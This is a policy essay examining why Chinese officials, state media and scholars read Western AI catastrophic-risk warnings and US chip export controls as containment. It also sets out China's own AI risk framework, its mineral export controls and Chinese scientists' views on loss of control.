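# How China and Developing Countries Read Western AI Safety Warnings as Containment

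## The warnings, the export controls and the charge of containment

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that companies use to build the most capable AI systems. Over the same years scientists, companies and governments, many of them Western, have warned that such systems could cause catastrophes. Chinese officials, many Chinese commentators, and some governments and writers in developing countries connect the two and believe the warnings help to keep other countries behind. They often call this containment, meaning a policy of holding back a rival state's technology, economy or power. Much of the dispute is over whether the United States and its allies are pursuing containment or trying to reduce a danger that all countries share.

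### The warnings

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public claim that advanced AI could cause mass harm. The harm could come from weapons that AI helps someone build, from cyberattacks, or from loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, says that some leading AI scientists in Western countries had voiced these fears for years before governments took them up. In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, published a paper with colleagues on extreme risks. They warned that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and they asked big technology companies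 to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The label "Western warnings" is convenient but loose, because the paper's Chinese co-authors included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Lan Xue, who chaired an expert committee on AI for China's science ministry.

Within weeks, China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration described the risks of frontier AI and the need for countries to cooperate against them, but it placed no new requirements on its signatories. Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier systems for dangerous abilities. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, many leading developers promised safeguards for their large models. Zhipu was the first Chinese company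 to join them.

AI scientists disagree about how likely such catastrophes are and how soon they might come. As Sheehan notes, some people in AI policy think the subject distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased sentencing software. Many Westerners, then, doubt the warnings without suspecting that anyone issues them in bad faith.

### Why chips matter

To train a model, a developer runs it over a vast quantity of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and AI chips suit the work because they carry out huge numbers of calculations at the same time, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Only a few companies can make the chips, which require some of the most sophisticated equipment in the world and a specialized kind of memory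 that is itself scarce. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that frontier systems depend increasingly on this hardware. A government that can cut off the chips, or the machines that make them, can therefore influence who trains a frontier model and at what cost.

How much influence the controls have depends on the chip. Most of them concern products made by the American company Nvidia, which developed a weaker processor, the H20, that it could sell in China. Nvidia's H200 delivers roughly six times the H20's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Good engineering can make up part of such a gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, another Nvidia chip designed to comply with the American limits at the time. R1's success is one reason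 to think the controls hinder Chinese developers without stopping them.

### The controls since October 2022

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to other countries, or require a license for it. The first broad rule on AI chips was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that decides on export licenses. From October 2022, exporters needed the bureau's permission to send certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, goods destined for Chinese supercomputers, and help from American citizens and companies with advanced chip production in China. Some requirements also applied to products that foreign companies make with American technology. The bureau said it would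 review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant gives a good reason not to.

The bureau said it had considered how chips and supercomputers contribute to "military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction" and to "human rights abuses". It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, do calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also mentioned China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

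In the same text, the bureau acknowledged that chipmaking equipment also has civilian uses in health care, communications and transportation. It controlled the equipment anyway because, it said, China deliberately removes the barriers between civilian research and its military industry (a strategy called military-civil fusion), so an exporter often cannot tell who the final user will be. This reasoning is the source of a lasting complaint about technology denial, which means refusing a country technology with civilian uses because it could also have military ones. If the bureau was right about military-civil fusion, a narrower rule would have been easy to evade. But the broader rule also affects hospitals and carmakers, whatever the bureau intended.

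Washington has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In 2023 the Biden administration extended them to less powerful chips. It added more between December 2024 and January 2025, including a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, explaining the last round, said the United States led the world in AI and "it's critical that we keep it that way". In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the tier rule. By July Nvidia was expecting licenses for the H20. Beijing then reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the chip and steered them toward domestic ones, according to a timeline in Energy Daily.

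A larger relaxation came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule put this into practice. For chips below a new performance limit, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, a change that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls significant. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, and by November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the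 company was no longer shipping them to China.

Two days later the United States tightened its rules again, this time on rented computing. The bureau had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that letting a customer use a computer over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country to rent chips that exporters could not ship to it. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. It formally removes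 most of the January 2025 tier rule, including a control on the trained parameters of some AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

As of early December 2026, an American exporter needs a license for any advanced AI chip going to China. The U.S. government considers applications for chips of the H200's class on their merits but is unlikely to approve stronger ones. The controls on chipmaking equipment remain, and Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that could further restrict sales to China by the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported the remark with evident approval; the People's Daily is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's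 Central Committee. Jetten objected to one country legislating for another and did not address whether AI is dangerous.

### Two separate objects of complaint

People who speak of containment may be objecting to the warnings, the export controls, or both. The two came from different sources and, at first, had different reasons behind them. The reasons the bureau gave in October 2022 concerned one state and what it would do with computing power, and did not include AI systems escaping human control. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors were worried about what AI could do in anybody's hands, including American hands. Weapons of mass destruction come up in both, but the bureau had in mind a government designing warheads on a supercomputer, whereas the warnings concern a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks.

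The first chip rule came some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before the Bletchley Declaration. The summits and joint statements of 2023 therefore cannot have been the excuse for that rule, whatever purpose the warnings served later. China signed the declaration while the rule was in force, so a government can evidently accept a warning in general terms and still dispute the controls.

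The two subjects have since moved closer together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced its November 2026 rule, called AI chips "super intelligence" chips. Many of the gravest warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The bureau still gave national security as its reason, but a reader in Beijing or Jakarta could understandably now see the safety warnings and the case for export controls as one argument.

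People who call US policy containment do not necessarily doubt the AI safety warnings. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities, use "technological containment" as a plain description of US policy toward China. Someone can agree with them that the chip controls are meant to slow China down and also believe all of the warnings.

### Three charges

The suspicion comes in three versions, which people often run together.

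The pretext charge is that the danger is invented or exaggerated to justify restrictions. Critics who make the double-standard charge accept that the danger is real but object that the restrictions bind rivals and spare those who impose them. The exclusion charge is that a few states and companies decide, without the rest of the world, what counts as a danger and who gets access to the technology. The first two charges are hard to combine because they usually differ on whether the danger is real, although a critic who thinks it is real but overstated may make both. The exclusion charge is compatible with either.

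Suppose that the science adviser to a West African government studies the tests of frontier models and concludes that such a model could help someone start an epidemic. She thinks the danger is real and that scientists have not exaggerated it, so she rejects the pretext charge. She also rejects the exclusion charge, because only a handful of states can train these models and she is content for them to write the rules and decide who may buy the hardware. She objects that the United States limits what others can build while its own companies keep building without a comparable limit. A treaty that bound all of the states able to train these models would satisfy her. It would not satisfy a colleague who thinks the epidemic risk is made up, or another who wants their country to have a vote.

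Different evidence bears on each charge. The pretext charge is partly about whether the danger is real, and the evidence on that includes tests of what AI systems can do and who else believes in the danger. Yao and Xue had no obvious interest in restrictions on China, so their signatures count against the idea that the danger is an American invention, though they cannot show what officials in Washington believe. The charge is also about motive, and officials' statements are part of the evidence on that. After the November 2026 rule, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted its chairman, John Moolenaar, giving two reasons: to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and to "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Together with Raimondo's remark, this is good evidence that staying ahead is one of the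 aims, but it does not show that the security aim is false. Neither Moolenaar nor Raimondo appealed to a catastrophic risk, so their statements are better evidence about the controls than about the warnings.

Motive hardly matters to the double-standard charge. The charge rests on whom a rule binds, whom it exempts, and what limits the United States places on its own developers. The November 2026 rule is a small example. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to the five added countries, but qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia may get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one. The bureau says it is worried that chips will leak to China. That could justify the difference if chips leak less often from American-owned data centers, which could be checked.

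The exclusion charge is about who drafts a rule, who gets an invitation and who can appeal. The bureau adopted the 2022 chip controls unilaterally and invited public comments after they had begun to take effect, though it promised to replace them if an international export-control group agreed on controls of its own. Fewer than thirty of the United Nations' 193 members signed at Bletchley. These facts can establish that most of the world was absent, but not whether those present were right about the danger.

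## The Chinese government's case against technology restrictions

In October 2023, a day after the United States extended its chip controls to more Nvidia processors, China announced a set of principles for governing AI worldwide, International Business Times reported. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't mention the United States or chips. But it already contains most of the official case against technology restrictions, and Chinese officials still cite it when they object to American controls.

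The ministry wrote that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It said developing countries should have more say, and it supported talks within the United Nations framework on an international institution to govern AI.

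China used softer language in the ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan proposes that countries "reduce and remove technology barriers" and help developing countries build and use AI, but it does not criticize exclusive groups or monopolies. Its passage on open-source software calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". China thus accepted that some technology is too sensitive to share freely, without specifying which technology or who should decide.

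President Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference a year later. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and not to put one country's security ahead of others'. He warned of a "new historical injustice" if developing countries fell behind, and promised them 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. He did not accuse any country by name. He also welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has 29 founding members, according to Caixin Global.

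China's ministries are blunter. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its rule sorting countries into tiers. In the foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, Guo accuses the United States of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China". He says that Washington is splitting the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy", and that its real purpose is to deprive developing countries, including China, of "the right to make their ...". The state-run newspaper China Daily used the harsher word "hegemony" instead of "supremacy" in its translation of the same remarks in Mo (2025), *China voices opposition to US new export rules*.

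Later statements use much the same vocabulary. In July 2026 another spokesperson, Lin Jian, opposed "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that in November Guo called the new American rule on rented computing "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", a term for one country enforcing its laws on companies abroad. The same day, the commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

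### The argument step by step

Taken together, these texts contain an argument that runs as follows:

1. Countries need AI in order to develop, so all of them have an equal right to build and use it.
2. The United States has stretched "national security" until it covers ordinary commerce and science.
3. It withholds from others what it and its friends go on using freely.
4. Its purpose is therefore to preserve its own dominance.

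Guo's answer of January 2025 comes closest to putting all of this in one place.

Chinese officials have put the most work into the claim about development. The Action Plan describes uses of AI in manufacturing, health care, education, farming and poverty reduction, and Guo warned that unequal access would open "another development divide". Few governments would dispute that AI could help poor countries, but a right to develop AI does not obviously include a right to buy another country's chips, because states ordinarily decide what their own companies may sell abroad. The foreign ministry calls restrictions on chip sales coercive but does not explain why. It could argue that when only a few companies can make a product, refusing to sell it has nearly the same effect as forbidding others to build with it. The phrase "technological monopolies" only hints at this argument.

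China is also an awkward example of a country in need. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Johanna Costigan thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world grows harder to sustain as its economic power increases. Beijing has also turned away American chips, the H20 and the H200, that Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, included self-reliance among the principles of Chinese AI policy in a September 2026 article, part of which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. A country that might lose its supplier at any time has good reason to learn to do without, but by late 2026 some of the shortage was Beijing's own choice.

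The ministries offer much less support for the claim that Washington has overstretched national security. In January 2025 the commerce ministry pointed out that American technology companies thought the tier rule hasty and excessive, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). Those companies stood to lose sales, but their complaints show that people outside China also found the rule too broad. Otherwise the ministries mostly repeat the claim. When a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning in November 2026 about reports that a Chinese university had obtained H200 chips despite the controls, Mao said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and again objected to overstretching, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

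None of these statements addresses the military reasons that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for its October 2022 controls, or explains where national security properly ends. China's own concept of national security is very broad. In Chen (2026), *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, the state security minister accused certain countries of having "securitized" economic and trade issues, but the same article calls security and development two wings of one body and describes the country as having come through tests in politics, economics, ideology and nature.

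Beijing has a stronger case when it complains of unequal treatment. The January 2025 rule essentially exempted about 18 countries, most of them close American allies, and capped the number of chips that some 120 others could buy, according to Reuters figures that Global Times reprinted. Guo described the rule fairly. The Trump administration has since dropped it, but the license requirements it added for five countries in November 2026 gave China a new example of unequal treatment.

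The strength of China's argument about unequal treatment depends on which danger the US government is trying to prevent. All export controls exempt domestic buyers. If the US fears that the Chinese military will use the chips, it can consistently let American companies keep using them. But if it fears that AI will escape human control, that danger also applies to American developers, and a rule that exempts them is much harder to defend.

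Guo asserted the conclusion about dominance without arguing for it. Guo inferred the motive from the effect, but a government that sincerely feared Chinese weapons might have drawn up the same tiers. Guo did not quote Raimondo's remark about keeping the American lead in AI, which would have been better evidence.

### Beijing's own warnings about AI

Chinese officials make this case without denying that AI is dangerous. The foreign ministry wrote in the Initiative that AI brings "unpredictable risks", that countries should stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it, and that developers should ensure it always remains under human control.

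TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards body, gave these principles a more technical form in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), released in September 2024 to put the Initiative into effect. China's official catalogue of AI risks and its complaint about exclusive groups therefore both derive from the Initiative. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the second version, released a year later, a standards roadmap and finds in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also saw it as meant to protect "the long-term survival of humanity", according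 to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Western scientists who warn of catastrophic risks use much the same language.

In the July 2026 speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "AI is always under human control". He objected to overstretched security immediately afterwards, and near the end of the speech he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically.

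Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech settles whether China's leaders worry, as many Western researchers do, that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Chinese policy has long demanded that AI be "controllable", and the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in the same forum, notes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and took more interest once those models neared the frontier. Lu leaves open whether this is opportunism. A sincere government could equally behave this way, since a country has more reason to fear powerful models when its own companies are building them.

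Chen's article of September 2026 is a fuller account of the dangers as Beijing sees them. It appeared in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary, sets out its six risks:

- hostile forces using fake video, text and online accounts to spread political rumors;
- cyberattacks that AI makes cheaper and easier;
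- spying, and leaks of data through foreign AI products;
- a widening technological imbalance between countries;
- harm to social order from opaque or biased algorithms;
- changes in how armies fight.

On cyberattacks, Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws had become an industrial process. The minister treated the models' abilities as a serious danger to Chinese infrastructure and did not suggest that anyone had exaggerated them.

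Chen lists six dangers of AI and places export controls under one of them, imbalance. Chen wrote that countries with an advantage in AI cite "safeguarding national security" when they blacklist companies, restrict technology, monopolize industry standards and keep their software closed. Chen therefore regards containment as one of AI's dangers and does not treat it as a reason to doubt the other five. The six do not include AI escaping human control. The article's remedies include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, and research into computing chips. Chen also promised to "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

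### Which charges Beijing makes

Beijing makes the exclusion charge most fully. It underlies Beijing's demands for a larger voice for developing countries and for an institution under the United Nations, and its objection to exclusive groups. Officials also make the double-standard charge, for instance when Xi objects to putting one country's security ahead of others', or when the foreign ministry asks for "equal rules for all countries". But in these texts they never ask what limits the United States places on its own AI developers, although the charge would have most force there.

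Beijing accuses Washington of exaggerating the threat that Chinese companies buying chips pose to American security. It does not call warnings of catastrophic AI risk a pretext for containment, because it issues similar warnings itself. When Chinese ministries criticize "overstretching the national security concept," they are objecting to export controls and company blacklists, though a foreign reader could easily mistake the phrase for a dismissal of AI safety.

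The word "containment" is also rarer in official statements than the dispute might suggest. In their statements on the chip rules of January 2025 and November 2026, the ministries accuse Washington of "suppressing" China and of abusing export controls. State media talk of containment more often, and readers abroad tend to confuse the two sources. For example, Global Times' report on the January 2025 rule begins with the commerce ministry's statement and ends with comments by a telecom industry observer, Ma Jihua, who says the United States is rallying a "small circle" of allies "aimed at containing China". Someone skimming the article could attribute Ma's words to the ministry.

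The difference matters because the speakers do not carry equal authority. In The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, the China scholar Alice Miller's rule of thumb is that a statement's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. Speeches by top leaders, statements by ministry spokespeople and editorials in the People's Daily, which represent the Party's Central Committee, therefore carry great weight. Specialists treat the newspaper's commentaries under pen names such as "Zhong Sheng" as partly authoritative. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* puts the People's Daily, the news agency Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV in the top tier of state media, with Global Times well below them. The People's Daily founded Global Times as a tabloid in 1993, according to Lingua Sinica.

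Hu Xijin, who edited Global Times from 2005 to 2021, told the news site Quartz in an interview quoted by China Digital Times that the paper often reflects what party officials actually think, while official statements are more cautious. Hu may well be right that some officials talk this way in private, though an editor has an obvious interest in seeming close to power. The paper's commentary is reasonable evidence of what the Party tolerates and perhaps of what some officials believe, but unlike a ministry statement, it does not commit the government to anything.

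*US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), a Global Times commentary, argues that Washington labels every Chinese advance a threat and then restricts it, as it did earlier with electric vehicles and batteries. The commentary's charge is that Washington uses the alleged danger from China as a pretext. It does not address whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe regardless of who controls it, so even Global Times does not necessarily attack the safety warnings when it writes about containment.

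### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports, including materials that other countries need for advanced technology. A 2024 notice bars, in principle, sales to the United States of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and requires stricter checks on buyers of graphite. China suspended these measures in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). A ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

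The controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals, reach further. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licenses for seven of the metals, including two used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October measures under a deal reached after a summit between Xi and President Trump. In November 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

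These measures are difficult to reconcile with the principles of 2023. China adopted them unilaterally and relied on its near-monopoly in refining. Chip and equipment makers use some of the materials, so the controls can disrupt the supply chain that the foreign ministry wanted to protect. The October 2025 rules also applied Chinese law to goods that foreigners make outside China, a practice Chinese officials call long-arm jurisdiction when the United States does it. Beijing justifies its ban on sales to military users with the same reasoning about dual-use goods that the United States gave for its chip controls.

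Beijing defends its own measures on two grounds, security and retaliation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Global Times that China's controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater instability in the world. The commerce ministry describes measures it may take against American chip rules as "countermeasures" in defense of China's sovereignty, security and development.

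Retaliation is a more persuasive defense than security, at least for the 2024 ban, which came after the first American chip controls and was aimed at the United States. It is less persuasive for rules that also burden manufacturers in countries that have imposed no restrictions on China. Beijing suspended both sets of controls during trade negotiations, and Zhou called the latest extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility, so security is probably not their only purpose. The same inference applies to Washington's controls, since it took a share of the proceeds when it let the H200 into China.

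China's conduct weakens the claim that unilateral controls on technology are wrong in principle. Beijing would have to argue instead that the American controls are broader than any real danger requires, which is the part of its case it has supported least. China's conduct does not show that the American controls are justified, however, because a government can be right about a rule while breaking a similar one.

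The Chinese government may soon have to make a similar judgment about AI itself. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and the 2023 Initiative encouraged this kind of sharing. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, cites media reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to some of these models. She cannot tell whether officials fear unsafe AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China reads Xi's speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open-source AI, partly because free Chinese models encourage other countries to depend on Chinese technology.

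## Chinese scholars, engineers and media on AI risk

Sheehan notes that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in AI policy than their American counterparts, because they sit on the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on new rules. According to Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, prudent experts avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable room to speak on subjects where its leaders have not settled on a view. Catastrophic AI risk seems to be one of those subjects, since Chinese experts disagree about it in public.

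### AI leadership as a tool of American power

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Huang Rihan, a journalism professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, argued in a Chinese journal that the United States uses its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony. The article appears in Chinese and English in *A Reshaped World?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

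Huang and Yao's reasoning is mainly economic. Large models need costly infrastructure and years of investment, so a country that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Developing countries compete largely on cheap labor, which AI makes less valuable. Huang and Yao think these countries must either learn core technologies from the leaders and become more dependent on them, or keep accepting the industries that rich countries move abroad and miss the new technology. Chip restrictions make it even harder to "overtake on the curve", a Chinese expression for using a new opportunity to pass the current leaders. Huang and Yao also describe the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks among the G7 countries, as an attempt to decide "preemptively" which values AI should follow.

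Huang and Yao call the result, in the English translation, a division between AI "haves" and "have-nots". The Chinese words, 高地 and 低谷, literally mean high ground and a low valley. They believe China is now influential enough to change this by uniting other countries. They propose that China share technology and data and lead a regional organization for large models, to win friends in the developing world and break up what they call America's "Technological Democratic Alliance". Their objection is partly to who leads, since they also want China to pursue rule-making power and technological leadership.

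Huang and Yao make the exclusion charge and also complain about the chip controls, but they do not accuse anyone of inventing the danger. Much of their article covers threats AI could pose to national security, including forged video, leaks of state data, cybercrime, automated warfare and mass unemployment, although they say little about AI escaping human control.

Their forecast was too gloomy about China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), cites the release of DeepSeek's R1 as confirmation that Chinese frontier AI is globally competitive. But China had engineers, capital and a huge home market, and the argument is stronger for countries that have none of these.

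*Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses the article alongside several Chinese policy documents. Arcesati observes that such pessimism became more common in China after Washington began restricting chips. The safety warnings of 2023 came later, so they are unlikely to have started it.

Some Chinese experts share this resentment and still believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It has a chapter on keeping AI safe, which includes preventing major global risks. It also criticizes countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and blockades "under the guise of 'technology control'", and adds that such measures have failed to stop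 AI from spreading. This comes close to the charge that safety warnings are a pretext for containment, but it disputes the stated purpose of the controls and treats the dangers as real.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reasons similarly in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), written shortly before a visit to China by President Trump. Xiao complains that talk of winning a race now dominates American AI policy, and asks Washington not to view all AI governance through "technological containment". Xiao worries that rivalry will crowd out work on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which threaten both countries. Chinese and American experts have continued to meet unofficially to discuss these risks and loss of control, and Xiao, who has observed these discussions, says that many on both sides have similar fears.

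### Scientists who expect serious danger

Chinese scientists were writing about catastrophic risks from AI before the chip controls existed. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both of Peking University, published a paper with five colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They considered a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. According to Sheehan, they wrote that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". One weakness, which Logogram points out, is that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AI human values and then, a paragraph later, calls the approach extremely difficult.

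The paper's date is still important evidence, because Huang Tiejun and Gao could not have been responding to the October 2022 chip rule or to ChatGPT. Similar arguments were already common among AI researchers abroad, so a suspicious reader might say the two had borrowed a Western fear. But they examined the argument as engineers, before anyone used it to defend restricting China's access to AI chips.

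Huang Tiejun also had a personal reason to resent American policy. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory, and by June 2025 the United States had put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Two years earlier he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that asked developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a mid-2025 interview he said he would rather speed up work on defenses than slow down work on AI, comparing defenses to a shield and AI to a spear, but he did not withdraw his support for the letter or start calling the danger exaggerated. His laboratory, however, has not produced much safety research.

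Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more to act on what he says about safety. His "AI-45° Law" holds that capability and safety should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. He thinks safety is behind. Logogram credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It rates SafeWork-R1, a model meant to have safety built in from the start, less highly because its training does not obviously differ from that of other frontier models.

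Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and worried more about fraud with forged video. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the risks.

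Andrew Yao, who published a paper with Hinton and Bengio in 2023, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to Singer and colleagues.

Others have concentrated on international cooperation. Xue Lan, Yao's co-author on that paper, signed two joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists about existential risks from AI. He also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that calls AI safety a global public good, meaning that governments would pay for tools such as risk tests and share them widely. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on existential risks from AI and signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote in the South China Morning Post in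 February 2025 that geopolitical tension was hindering scientific collaboration, but urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks anyway.

Fu Ying disagrees with Bengio about open-source models. Bengio warns that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepts that such models may be easier to misuse but argues that openness makes their faults easier to find. Her view suits Chinese companies, which produce many of the leading open models. But their dispute is about how to make AI safe, and she does not question Bengio's motives.

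Logogram thinks it unlikely that Chinese scientists' remarks about AI risk are all a performance for foreigners. The scientists it covers made most of these remarks in Chinese, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some experts may talk about safety to look far-sighted, but that is more reason to doubt those who took up the subject recently than to doubt Huang Tiejun, who was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain in 2015.

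These scientists are not a representative sample. Logogram chose Huang Tiejun, Zhou and Zhang partly because they are among the most vocal on safety. Singer and colleagues describe the wider group as a minority in Chinese AI policy, where growth and competitiveness come first.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, several of these experts helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research institutes under the industry ministry.

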